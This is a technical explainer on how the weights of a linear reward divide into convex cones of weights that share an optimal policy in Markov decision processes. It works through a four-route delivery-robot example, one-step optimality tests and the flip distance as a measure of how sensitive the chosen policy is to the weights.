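# How Linear Reward Weights Divide into Regions with the Same Optimal Behavior

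## Rewards as weighted sums, and the policies they select

A reward function gives a number to each action a robot or software agent can take, and the agent's planner looks for the behavior with the highest total. In robotics and in much of planning research, that number is a weighted sum. The designer picks a few measurable quantities, called *features*, such as travel time, energy or distance from obstacles, then multiplies each one by a weight and adds the results. The list of weights is the *weight vector*.

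Part of the appeal is that people can read such a list. A weight of 1 on minutes and 1 on metres of mud makes a metre of mud exactly as bad as an extra minute. But a planner computes the robot's behavior from these weights, and working out what the robot will do takes some geometry.

A delivery robot will serve as the example throughout. It has to carry a parcel from a depot to a customer, and it has four routes:

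| Route | Minutes | Metres of mud |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 1.5 |

The cost of a route is w_time × minutes + w_mud × metres, and the robot takes the route with the lowest cost. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so this route also has the highest reward. The general definitions below use rewards, while the robot example uses costs.

### The decision process

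The standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process. The finite version, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes in detail, has finite sets of states and actions. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and the starting distribution p₀ gives the chance of beginning in each state. The process is called "Markov" because the chance of each next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent receives a reward at every step.

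A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a randomized one chooses its action at random with fixed probabilities. Grand-Clément proves that some deterministic policy that uses only the current state does at least as well as every other policy, including randomized policies and those that use the whole history of the run. This leaves a finite but usually long list of candidates. With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰ such policies, a little over a million.

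Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. With a *discount factor* γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. If γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The *return* of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return. Several policies can tie for the highest return, so "an optimal policy" is safer wording than "the optimal policy".

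The delivery robot makes a decision in only one state, the depot, where it chooses among four actions. Each action is a route to the customer's door, so a deterministic policy is a choice of route. The discount factor has no effect because the only decision is at step 0.

### Feature counts and return

Write φ(s, a) for the list of feature values at a step where the agent takes action a in state s, and w for the weight vector. The reward for that step is the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding:

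R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a).

The return of a policy π is then the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ, aₜ), where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. The weights are the same at every step and in every possible run, so they can move outside both the sum and the expectation:

return of π = w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = w · μ(π).

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's *feature counts*, the expected discounted total of each feature when the agent follows π. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) calls the same object the "feature expectation". Route A has feature counts (4, 6), and the table above lists the feature counts of all the robot's deterministic policies.

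A policy may be a table with thousands of entries, but for any given weights its return depends on only k numbers, its feature counts. These depend on the policy and its environment, not on the weights. If the designer changes the weights, route A still takes 4 minutes and crosses 6 metres of mud, though its rank may change. Two policies with equal feature counts have equal returns under every weight vector, even if they never take the same action.

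### The polytope of feature counts

The robot can also randomize. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between routes B and C, its expected time is 8 minutes and its expected mud is 1 metre, which is halfway between B and C on a graph of minutes against mud. The points for all mixtures of A, B and C fill the triangle with those three routes at its corners. Route D lies inside this triangle. If the robot takes A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/4 and C with probability 7/12, it averages exactly 8 minutes and 1.5 metres of mud, the same as D.

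Every finite decision process has a picture of this kind, usually in more dimensions. The feature counts of all policies fill a *convex polytope*, a flat-sided solid made up of all the weighted averages of finitely many points. The proof goes by way of a more detailed count. Let η(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. These numbers cannot be negative, and they have to balance: the visits to a state s′ must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow in from elsewhere,

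Σₐ η(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) η(s, a), for every state s′.

Conversely, any non-negative numbers that balance in this way come from a policy that takes action a in state s with probability η(s, a) / Σ_b η(s, b), and any action in states the agent never visits. So the possible values of η are exactly the solutions of a finite list of linear equations and inequalities. The entries of η always sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the set of solutions is bounded and is therefore a polytope. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, state the same result for what they call occupancy measures, and add that for |S| states and |A| actions the polytope lies in a space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions.

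The feature counts μ(π) are the sum of η(s, a) φ(s, a) over all states and actions. This sum is linear in η, so it maps the polytope of possible η to a polytope of feature counts. Grand-Clément concludes that the return vectors policies can achieve, with one entry per reward, are the weighted averages of those that deterministic policies achieve. If each feature is treated as a reward, these return vectors are the feature counts.

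A deterministic policy need not sit at a corner of the final shape. For the robot's single decision, the formula gives 1 × (4 − 1) = 3 dimensions, and the polytope of η is a tetrahedron with one corner for each route. Recording only minutes and mud flattens this tetrahedron onto a plane, where the corner for D lands inside the triangle formed by the other three.

The argument requires the transition probabilities to be the same for every feature. Grand-Clément gives an example with two models of the world, each with its own transitions, in which the returns of policies that depend only on the current state trace a curve instead of filling a convex shape. A single robot measuring several features in a single world automatically meets the condition.

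Planning now means maximizing the linear function w · μ over a polytope. This is a linear program, which standard solvers can handle, and the maximum always occurs at one or more corners. For the robot, we can find it by eye. All points with the same cost lie on a straight line across the graph, and the weights fix the line's slope. As the line slides towards lower cost, the last point of the triangle it touches is the robot's choice. This is normally a single corner, but if the line is parallel to the edge it touches last, every point on that edge ties.

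### Where weighted sums are used, and why they look readable

Many of these ideas come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behavior. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by characterizing all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that an expert's reward is a linear combination of known features. Its motivating example is driving, where people can demonstrate what they want far more easily than they can specify the trade-offs between considerations.

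Their method, as Gammelli and colleagues present it, keeps a growing list of policies. Each round finds the weight vector of length at most 1 under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, plans for that vector, and adds the new policy to the list. The rounds stop once the margin is small. The method does not need to recover the expert's real weights, and the reason is the formula for the return. If the learner's feature counts are within a distance ε of the expert's, then for any w of length at most 1,

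|w · μ(learner) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε,

so the learner does nearly as well as the expert whatever the real weights are. This is reassuring for anyone who wants good driving and rather less so for anyone who wants to know what the expert cares about. Gammelli and colleagues point out that many rewards can make the same policy optimal, and that the weight vector made up entirely of zeros "explains" any behavior at all, because under it every policy ties.

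Robot preference learning gets at the weights by asking. In the setup of Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, a person sees two possible motions of a robot arm and picks the better one. When the arm carries a cup of coffee, the features that matter are its distance from a laptop, its distance from a person, its height above the table and how upright the cup stays. The robot assumes that the person picks motion 1 over motion 2 with probability

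1 / (1 + exp(−β(w · φ₁ − w · φ₂))),

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the feature totals of the two motions and β measures how reliably the answers follow the reward. Each answer then makes some weight vectors more plausible and others less. Merker and colleagues start from the observation that people cannot attend to everything while they teach, so that demonstrations may pin down the weight on the laptop and leave the weight on the person nearly open. A system of this sort may have to act on a whole set of candidate weight vectors, with no single one to plan for.

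Designers also tune weights by hand. They run the planner, adjust a weight if they dislike the result, and try again. Shi and Knox (2026) observe in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that even experts commonly arrive at their reward functions by trial and error.

A weighted sum can represent complicated rewards because the features themselves can be as complex as one likes. A feature might be the square of a speed or the output of a neural network, and the reward would still be linear in the weights. This is the usual answer to the objection that weighted sums are too crude, and *Improving through Interaction* (2026) gives it for its own model of what users want from a robot. The answer is mathematically sound, but the more complex the features become, the less a reader can learn from their names.

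With plain features, the names do help, and Shi and Knox count interpretability among the advantages of linear rewards. Their examples of reward terms include trip duration in seconds and trip cost in dollars, so the ratio of the two weights is an exchange rate in dollars per second saved. Researchers also read weights as priorities. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), which tests reward learning on a simulated robot arm, describes its linear rewards as trade-offs, such as prioritizing keeping sharp objects away from a person over keeping the end of the arm cool.

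However, reading weights as priorities is risky if the features have different scales. In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) warn that an objective with much larger values than the rest can dominate the sum even when its weight is small.

### One weight vector, four costs

Suppose that the robot's designer sets both weights to 1. The costs are:

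| Route | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 4 + 1 × 6 | 10 |
| B | 1 × 6 + 1 × 2 | 8 |
| C | 1 × 10 + 1 × 0 | 10 |
| D | 1 × 8 + 1 × 1.5 | 9.5 |

The robot takes route B. It would do the same with weights (2, 2), since doubling both weights doubles all four costs and does not change their order. As Shi and Knox put it, only the direction of the weight vector matters, so the size of a single weight can't be interpreted without knowing the others.

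The units matter just as much. If an engineer starts to record mud in centimetres and leaves the weights at (1, 1), the costs become 604, 206, 10 and 158, and the robot takes the ten-minute detour along C. Cutting the weight on mud to 0.01 would restore the old behavior, because (1, 0.01) with mud in centimetres expresses the same trade-off as (1, 1) with mud in metres.

With the units fixed, a reader who knows the four routes can work out that (1, 1) leads to B. But (1, 1) is only one direction among infinitely many, and the designer may have had no strong reason for choosing 1 over 0.8 or 1.5. The exact figure hardly matters if the robot would take B under all of these, but it matters a great deal if a slightly different figure would change the route. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) uses the term "weight set decomposition" for grouping weights by the option they make best.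 For linear rewards, each group is a cone. Which weight vectors, apart from (1, 1) and its multiples, would still send the robot along route B?

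## Proof that each optimal policy owns a cone of weights

The robot takes route B when B costs no more than any other route. Compared with A, this means

6 w_time + 2 w_mud ≤ 4 w_time + 6 w_mud,

which simplifies to w_mud ≥ 0.5 w_time. The comparison with C gives w_mud ≤ 2 w_time. The comparison with D gives w_mud ≤ 4 w_time, which adds nothing, because non-negative weights that pass the test against C always pass this one too.

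Only the ratio of the weights matters here. Write ρ for w_mud / w_time, which is the number of minutes that the robot will spend to avoid a metre of mud. Route B is best when ρ lies between 0.5 and 2, and the same arithmetic for the other routes completes the map:

| Best route | Ratio ρ | Direction of the weight vector | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.5 | 0° to 26.6° | 26.6° |
| B | 0.5 to 2 | 26.6° to 63.4° | 36.9° |
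| C | 2 and above | 63.4° to 90° | 26.6° |

The angles come from drawing each weight vector as an arrow from the origin, with w_time on the horizontal axis and w_mud on the vertical. All vectors with the same ratio lie on one ray, so a range of ratios forms a wedge with its point at the origin. The designer's vector, (1, 1), lies along the middle of B's wedge, and replacing either 1 with 0.8 or 1.5 would not change the route.

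The lowest available cost varies continuously with ρ, even where the optimal route changes. With w_time fixed at 1, this cost is 4 + 6ρ for ρ from 0 to 0.5, 6 + 2ρ from 0.5 to 2, and 10 from there on. At ρ = 0.5, routes A and B both cost 7, but the optimal trip jumps from 4 minutes and 6 metres of mud to 6 minutes and 2 metres.

### The proof for any finite decision process

Because returns are dot products, the condition for a policy π to be optimal for the weight vector w is

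w · (μ(π) − μ(π′)) ≥ 0 for every policy π′.

The set of all w that satisfy it is the *optimality region* of π.

For a single rival π′ with different feature counts, the difference μ(π) − μ(π′) is a fixed vector d. The weight vectors with w · d ≥ 0 form a half-space, which consists of the flat surface w · d = 0 and everything on one side of it. The surface passes through the origin because 0 · d = 0. In the robot's drawing, the surface for A and B is the line w_mud = 0.5 w_time.

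The optimality region is the intersection of these half-spaces, one for each rival. Each half-space is closed, meaning that it includes its border. It is also convex, since if two weight vectors satisfy the inequality, so does every point on the line segment between them. If w satisfies the inequality, so does any non-negative multiple of w. Intersections preserve these three properties, so the region is a closed convex cone.

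Because each cone is convex, a policy that is optimal at two settings of the weights is also optimal at every setting on the line segment between them, so a designer doesn't need to run the planner again for those settings.

We only need to compare π with the corners of the polytope of feature counts, even though there are infinitely many policies once randomized ones are included. The feature counts of any policy are a weighted average of the corners, so if π does at least as well as each corner, it does at least as well as every policy. Since the polytope has finitely many corners, the cone has finitely many flat sides.

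The cones together cover the whole space of weights. For any w, some corner has the highest return, so w lies in the cone of the deterministic policy at that corner.

Suppose w lies in the regions of both π and π′, whose feature counts differ. Each policy does at least as well as the other, so their returns are equal and w lies on the surface w · (μ(π) − μ(π′)) = 0. Conversely, if w lies on this surface and in the region of π, then π′ ties with an optimal policy and is optimal too. The overlap is therefore exactly the part of π's region that lies on the surface and, by the same argument, exactly the part of π′'s region that does. Each region lies entirely on one side of the surface, so the overlap is a *face* of both cones. In three dimensions, a face is a flat side, an edge or the tip (or the whole cone, if it lies flat in the surface). The regions of different corners therefore meet along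 whole faces, not partway along a side like bricks in a staggered wall.

The weights are on a *boundary* when two policies with different feature counts are both optimal. A *flip* is the change of optimal policy when the weights cross a boundary.

*Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* proves these statements for multi-objective problems in general. It uses costs rather than rewards, and its weights are non-negative and add up to 1, which corresponds to taking a flat slice through the cones. The paper traces most of the results to a 2010 article on integer programs and fixes some technical flaws in that article's proofs, though none of the flaws made a statement false. The new proofs require that every weight vector has a best option and that certain limit points are included. A finite decision process meets both conditions because its polytope is closed and bounded.

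How large each cone looks depends on how we slice it and which units we use. For the robot, mud's share of the total weight runs from 0 to 1, with boundaries at 1/3 and 2/3, so each route gets a third. Measured by angle, B gets 41%. If the engineer records mud in centimetres, B's wedge is less than 1° wide and C's is almost 89°. The three regions still correspond to the same three ranges of exchange rates between time and mud, so we can infer little from their apparent sizes about how likely each route is.

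### The normal fan

Geometers call this arrangement of cones the *normal fan* of a polytope. Hoşten and Thomas define the normal cone of a face F of a polyhedron P as the set of vectors ω for which ω · x′ ≥ ω · x for all x′ in F and all x in P. If P is the polytope of feature counts and F is one of its corners, the normal cone of F is that corner's optimality region. The normal fan is the collection of normal cones of all the faces of P.

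Grouping objectives by the solutions they select also predates its use in robotics. Sturmfels and Thomas (1997), in *Variation of cost functions in integer programming*, fixed the constraint matrix in a family of integer programs and treated two cost vectors as equivalent if they gave the same optimal solutions for every right-hand side. They constructed a polytope whose normal cones are the equivalence classes.

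In a space of k weights, a face of dimension d has a normal cone of dimension k − d. For the robot, the cones of corners A, B and C are two-dimensional wedges, the cone of the edge from A to B is the ray ρ = 0.5, and the cone of the whole triangle is only the origin, where every route ties at zero.

The robot's full fan includes negative weights, which reward the robot for taking longer or crossing mud. The regions for A and C expand to cover these weights, each widening to about 161.6°. They meet along the direction (−1, −1), where both routes have a total penalty of −10. B's region does not change because it already lies between the other two.

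### Why only corners have regions with any width

A cone can be so thin that a small error in the weights moves them outside it. Whether a policy's cone is this thin depends on where the policy's feature counts lie in the polytope.

If a policy's feature expectations lie at a corner of the set of achievable feature expectations, some weight vector w gives that corner a higher reward than every other corner by a positive margin. There are finitely many corners, so there is a smallest margin, and any small enough change to w leaves all the margins positive. The region of weights where the policy is optimal therefore contains a ball around w, so it has the full dimension of the weight space.

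If a policy's feature counts do not lie at a corner, they are an average, with positive proportions, of at least two distinct corners v₁, v₂, …. The policy's reward is the same average of the corners' rewards, so it equals the maximum only if every one of those rewards does. The policy is therefore optimal for exactly the weights w that make all of these corners optimal. Those weights lie in the hyperplane w · (v₁ − v₂) = 0, so the policy's region has zero volume.

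*Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* adds that any set of options containing a best choice for every weight vector must include all the corners, so the corners are the smallest such set. If the weights are non-negative costs, the corners in question are those that no other point of the polytope beats on every feature.

The paper also proves that strict rankings lead to corners. Suppose the designer wants to minimize mud first and consider time only to break ties. This ranking selects route C, which has its own region, so any ρ above 2 gives the same result and mud doesn't need an infinite weight.

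### Route D and other policies that no weights select

D is never optimal, even though no other route beats it on both features. A and B are faster but muddier, and C is cleaner but slower. D matches or beats B only when ρ is at least 4, and it matches or beats C only when ρ is at most 4/3, so no ρ satisfies both conditions.

This is because, on average, the coin toss between B and C takes as long as D and crosses half a metre less mud. When mud has a positive weight, the coin toss therefore has a lower expected cost than D. That expected cost is the average of the costs of B and C, so at least one of them has a lower cost than D. When mud has no weight, A has the lowest cost because it is the fastest.

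Przybylski, Klamroth and Lacour (2019), in *A Simple and Efficient Dichotomic Search Algorithm*, call options like D "nonsupported". They note that in multi-objective integer programs, such as assigning workers to jobs under several costs, these may make up the majority of the nondominated options, meaning those for which no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

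No choice of these two weights makes the robot take D. A designer who wants D could forbid trips that cross more than 1.5 metres of mud, since D is the fastest route that complies. Alternatively, if long stretches of mud are disproportionately hard to cross, the designer could count the cube of the metres instead. With a weight of 1 on minutes and 0.5 on cubed metres, the weighted totals for A, B, C and D are 112, 10, 10 and about 9.7, so the robot takes D, the lowest. The new feature works because it moves the corners, which changing the weights cannot do.

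Reducing the mud in D shows how a region opens up. With 1 metre of mud instead of 1.5, D would lie on the edge between B and C and be optimal only at ρ = 2, where it would tie with both. With 0.9 metres, D would be a corner and would be optimal for ρ between about 1.82 and 2.22, a wedge 4.6° wide.

A policy is *potentially optimal* if it is optimal for at least one allowed nonzero weight vector. The version of D that can tie for optimal but is never strictly best is therefore potentially optimal. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) uses "nondominated" more strictly, for a policy that is strictly better than all others for some allowed reward. In multi-objective optimization, "nondominated" usually means that no other option is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. The original D is nondominated in this sense, even though it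 is not potentially optimal.

### Checking one step at a time

Using the definition of the region directly means comparing the policy with every deterministic policy, and the ten-state example has more than a million of them. The characterization of optimal rewards in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* leads to far fewer comparisons, in which the agent departs from its policy for only one step.

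Let μ(π, s) be the feature counts when the agent starts in state s and follows π. If it takes action a in s first and follows π afterwards, its feature counts are φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) μ(π, s′), where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The departure does not pay if

w · [μ(π, s) − φ(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) μ(π, s′)] ≥ 0.

A policy is optimal from every state exactly when this inequality holds for all s and a. For each state and action, the term in brackets is a fixed vector, so each inequality again defines a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin.

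The inequalities are necessary for π to be optimal. If one fails at a state s, the agent can do better from s by departing from π once.

For the other direction, suppose that every inequality holds and let π′ be any policy that depends only on the current state. Following π′ for one step and then returning to π is no better than following π throughout. Following π′ for two steps before returning is no better than following it for one, because after the first step, returning to π immediately is at least as good as taking another step with π′. By induction, following π′ for any number of steps n before returning is no better than following π throughout. The choice of policy after step n changes the return by at most γⁿ times a fixed constant, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so following π′ forever is no better than following π. By the result in the previous section, some policy that depends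 only on the current state does at least as well as every other policy, so π is optimal.

Each state has |A| − 1 alternatives to the policy's own action, so there are |S|(|A| − 1) inequalities in all. With ten states and four actions, there are 30. The delivery robot has one state, so its short list and the full list of routes give the same three comparisons.

In Ng and Russell's original setting, the reward depends only on the state. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* works through the algebra for this case. The reward at s is the same for every action, so it cancels, and the condition compares only the expected value of the next state.

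*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) restates the result for weighted features and calls the region a "behavioral equivalence class". Its example is a grid of six cells, with one feature for white cells and one for grey. The agent can move in four directions, and the run ends at the top left cell. The paper plots the region for a policy that goes around the grey cell even from the top right corner. In this region, both weights are negative, and the grey weight is negative enough to make the detour worthwhile. Comparing the policy's action with the three alternatives in each of the six states gives up to 18 inequalities, but nearly all of them are redundant because the region is a wedge in the plane, which has only two sides.

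### Neighboring regions usually differ in one action

Oh and Kim represent the regions as a graph, with a point for each region and a line between two points if their regions adjoin. Przybylski and colleagues make "adjoin" precise by calling two corners adjacent if their regions share a face one dimension lower than the regions. This face is a ray in the plane and a flat side in three dimensions. An ordinary flip takes place between adjacent regions.

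Li and colleagues prove that if every state has a positive chance of being the starting state, the deterministic policies at two adjacent corners almost surely differ in only one state's action. A policy in a process with ten states and four actions then has at most 30 possible neighbors. Some search algorithms rely on this fact.

To see why this is plausible, suppose that two adjacent policies differ in states s₁ and s₂. Both policies are optimal along their shared boundary, so the two actions at s₁ must tie there, and so must the two actions at s₂. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences in feature counts between the two actions at each state. Every point on the boundary must then satisfy both w · d₁ = 0 and w · d₂ = 0. Each equation alone defines a surface of the same dimension as the boundary, so both can hold along the whole boundary only if d₁ and d₂ are parallel. With arbitrary transition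 probabilities and feature values, this is very unlikely.

Li and colleagues give a geometric proof. Gradually mixing the action probabilities of two policies moves the feature counts along a straight line if the policies differ in only one state, but along a curve for almost all transitions and rewards if they differ in several. An edge of the polytope is straight, and mixtures of the policies at its ends have to fill it, so those policies can differ in only one state.

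"Almost surely" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of all possible transition probabilities and rewards. But people build gridworlds from a few types of cell with whole-number features, and often make every move deterministic, rather than drawing them at random from this space. In a symmetrical grid, a cell and its mirror image offer the same trade-off, so d₁ and d₂ are equal and both cells change action at the same weights. Such a grid is one of the exceptions by construction, so the theorem does not cover it.

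The delivery robot has the same problem if we add a second depot with the same four routes and the robot starts each day at either depot with equal probability. At ρ = 0.5 it switches from A to B at both depots, so the policies "A from both" and "B from both" are neighbors that differ in two states. Choosing A from one depot and B from the other gives feature counts of (5, 4), halfway along the edge between those two policies.

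A small irregularity makes the theorem's conclusion hold again. If route A takes 4.1 minutes from the second depot, the robot switches there at ρ = 0.475, and between 0.475 and 0.5 it uses different routes from the two depots. This region is only 0.025 wide, so a designer who adjusts ρ in steps of 0.1 could easily miss it and see the routes from both depots change together, much as before.

Changing one action can also change every later step of the trip, for example when that action is the choice at a fork between two long roads.

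### Ties and identical feature counts

On a boundary such as ρ = 0.5, the robot acts optimally whether it takes A, takes B or chooses between them at random. Li and colleagues prove that the optimal policies for any given reward are exactly the mixtures of the optimal deterministic ones. Which of these the robot follows depends on how its planner breaks ties, which the weights don't specify.

Boundaries have zero volume, so weights drawn at random would almost never land on one. Weights chosen by hand are more likely to, because designers like round numbers and features measured in whole units tend to put the boundaries at round ratios. The robot's two boundaries run through the weight vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2), which a designer might choose to mean "time matters twice as much" or "mud matters twice as much".

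Brown and Niekum point out that if two different actions are both optimal in the same state, each must do at least as well as the other. These two inequalities combine into an equation, which restricts the possible weights to a surface. For example, if an optimal robot sometimes takes B and sometimes C from the same depot, ρ must be exactly 2.

Zero weights cause another kind of tie. If time has no weight, a mud-free route that takes an hour is just as good as C, which takes ten minutes. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* keeps weight vectors with zeros in the set so that the set includes its border, but only strictly positive weights guarantee that no other option beats the chosen one on some feature without doing worse on another.

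Policies with equal feature counts tie under every weight vector, so some ties cover a whole region. Strictly speaking, a region therefore belongs to a vector of feature counts, which many policies may share. For example, 70 shortest paths connect opposite corners of an open five-by-five grid of cells. If the only feature is the number of steps, someone who knows the weights can predict the length of the trip but not which of the 70 paths the robot will take.

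Features can also be redundant. If a run never ends and each step counts exactly one feature, such as the color of the current cell, then every policy's feature counts add up to 1/(1 − γ). Adding the same number to all the weights therefore changes every return by the same amount. For example, adding 3 to both weights turns (−1, −3) into (2, 0), so these vectors lead to identical behavior, although the first appears to penalize both colors and the second to reward the first color. In Brown and Niekum's grid, the signs matter because the agent can end the run and stop accumulating reward.

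### Optimal from the start, or from every state

The one-step inequalities cover all states, including any that the robot never visits, but the return that defines the region counts only rewards collected from the starting distribution onwards. The two tests give the same result if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. Li and colleagues prove that a policy with the highest return is then optimal from every state. As long as they are all positive, the exact probabilities change the shape of the polytope but not any policy's region.

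The tests can give different results when the robot always starts in the same place. Suppose the robot with two identical depots now always starts at the first, and its policy is to take B from there and A from the second. Judged from the start, this policy is optimal for every ρ between 0.5 and 2, since the robot never reaches the second depot. To be optimal from every state, the policy must also make the best choice at the second depot, and A is the best choice there only if ρ is at most 0.5. Only ρ = 0.5 passes both tests, so the policy's region of weights shrinks from a wedge of 36.9° to a single ray.

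If we check the inequalities only at the states that the policy visits, a policy can pass without being optimal. Suppose a side street leads from the first depot to a junction, the robot never takes it, and the policy's action at the junction is to drive into the swamp. In the one-step test, the side street's value is calculated as if the robot followed its policy after turning onto it, so the value is low. But with a better turn at the junction, the side street might be the best route. A correct test can compare whole policies from the start state, or it can search for actions at the unvisited states that make all the inequalities hold.

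The region judged from the start state is the right one for predicting the robot's usual trips. If the company may later move the robot to the second depot, the smaller region applies, because the actions listed for that depot also matter.

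## Sensitivity analysis: how far the weights are from a change in behavior

Every weight vector in B's wedge sends the robot along the same route, but a small error in the weights can change the route if the designer picks (1, 0.51), while it takes a much larger error at (1, 1). The *flip distance* measures this margin for error as the length of the smallest change that brings a weight vector to a boundary of its optimality region.

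### Similar weights can lead to different routes

It is tempting to judge this from the weights alone and to treat two vectors as interchangeable if they look alike. A common measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. For the delivery robot it is a poor guide:

| Weight vectors | Cosine similarity | Routes |
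|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.45) and (1, 0.55) | 0.997 | A and B |
| (1, 0.55) and (1, 1.95) | 0.829 | B and B |

The boundary at ρ = 0.5 lies between the first two vectors, and no boundary separates the other two. We need the table of routes to see this, because where two policies tie depends on their feature counts, which depend on the roads and the mud.

### Deriving the flip distance

Suppose the planner has found a policy π that is optimal from every state. The one-step inequalities from the previous section have the form w · d(s, a) ≥ 0. The term in brackets, d(s, a), is the feature counts from following π from s minus those from taking action a once and then following π.

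Now add a change v to the weights, so that the left side becomes w · d + v · d. The product v · d can't fall below −‖v‖ ‖d‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v, and it reaches this value when v points directly against d. The inequality therefore survives every change shorter than w · d / ‖d‖, while a change of exactly this length in the worst direction produces a tie. The nearest tie is the smallest of these lengths:

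flip distance = min over (s, a) of w · d(s, a) / ‖d(s, a)‖.

The minimum excludes any action with d(s, a) = 0, including π's own, because no change to the weights can separate such an action from π's choice. The change that reaches the nearest surface is no longer than the distance to any other, so it satisfies all the other inequalities and ends on the boundary of π's region.

*PolyStepOR* (2026) studies optimizers that use predicted costs to choose among finitely many decisions, and it proves the same formula for whole decisions. It also covers costs that depend linearly on a smaller set of parameters, as when a designer uses a few weights to set the rewards of many states and actions.

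For the robot at (1, 0.55), we compare each rival with B. Because these are costs, the difference is the rival's feature counts minus B's:

| Rival | Difference (minutes, mud) | Extra cost | Length of difference | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 4) | 0.2 | 4.47 | 0.045 |
| C | (4, −2) | 2.9 | 4.47 | 0.65 |
| D | (2, −0.5) | 1.725 | 2.06 | 0.84 |

The flip distance is 0.045, and the nearest tie is at (1.02, 0.51). D is never optimal, so its surface is not a boundary. Including it doesn't change the flip distance, because a redundant surface can't be nearer than the real boundary.

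Using single steps instead of whole policies doesn't change the result. If an agent takes action a every time it visits s and otherwise follows π, its feature counts differ from π's by d(s, a) multiplied by its expected discounted number of visits to s. The number of visits cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the distance. With ten states and four actions, the designer solves a set of linear equations for the feature counts from each state, then does 30 divisions.

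The one-step formula also counts flips in states the robot may never reach. For a robot that always starts at the same depot, it can therefore give a cautious underestimate of how far the weights can move before the robot's trip changes.

### Choosing a scale for the distance

Doubling the weights from (1, 0.55) to (2, 1.1) doubles the flip distance but does not change the robot's behavior. Dividing the distance by the length of the weight vector removes the effect of scale and gives the sine of the angle between the vector and the boundary. The vector (1, 0.55) is 2.2° from its nearest boundary, and (1, 1) is 18.4° from both of its boundaries.

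Angles still depend on the units of the features. If the engineer records mud in centimetres and rescales its weight to 0.0055, the trade-off is the same, but the flip distance shrinks to about 0.0005. *PolyStepOR* proves the formula for any way of measuring the length of a change, provided that the denominator changes to match. One useful choice is to measure the change in each weight as a percentage of that weight. The smallest percentage error in all the weights that can cause a tie is then

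min over (s, a) of w · d(s, a) / Σᵢ |wᵢ dᵢ(s, a)|,

whatever the units. For (1, 0.55), this is 0.2 / 4.2, or 4.8%. For (1, 1), it is 33%.

A designer who wants the robot to keep to B can choose the direction with the largest flip distance, which is (1, 1) when distance is measured by angle. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) similarly chooses reward functions from the interior of an optimality region, with a margin within which perturbations don't change the achieved value.

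### One weight at a time

Planning can be written as a linear program, and software for solving linear programs has long included sensitivity analysis. For each coefficient of the objective, this analysis gives the range over which the current solution stays optimal if the other coefficients stay fixed. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, list this analysis among the advantages of treating a decision process as a linear program, because it helps quantify how strongly the optimal policy responds to changes in the reward.

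Applied to the robot's two weights at (1, 0.55), the method gives these ranges:

| Weight | Current value | B stays optimal from | to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 0.275 | 1.1 |
| Mud | 0.55 | 0.5 | 2 |

Each range is correct on its own, but staying within both does not guarantee that the robot keeps the same behavior. The vector (1.08, 0.51) lies within both ranges, yet with these weights the robot takes A, which has a cost of 7.38, compared with 7.50 for B.

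The ranges do imply a weaker guarantee when several weights change at once. If each change is measured as a percentage of the change allowed for that weight, and the percentages add up to no more than 100, the current policy is still optimal. Textbooks call this the *100 percent rule*. It holds because the region is convex, so it contains every weighted average of the ranges' endpoints. The vector (1.08, 0.51) uses 80% of the allowed increase for time and 80% of the allowed decrease for mud. These add up to 160%, so the rule doesn't guarantee that the current policy is still optimal.

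The gap between single and joint changes grows with the number of features. If a change of size a in any one of k weights reaches a boundary, a joint change can reach it at distance a/√k. With 25 features, a designer who relies on the individual ranges would overestimate the flip distance by a factor of five.

Oh and Kim point out that, for decision processes, a solver's sensitivity analysis treats the reward of each state and action independently, so it doesn't give the exact joint boundary. But a designer who raises the weight on mud changes the reward of every muddy step at once. The ranges are not much use to this designer unless they apply to the weights, as in the table above.

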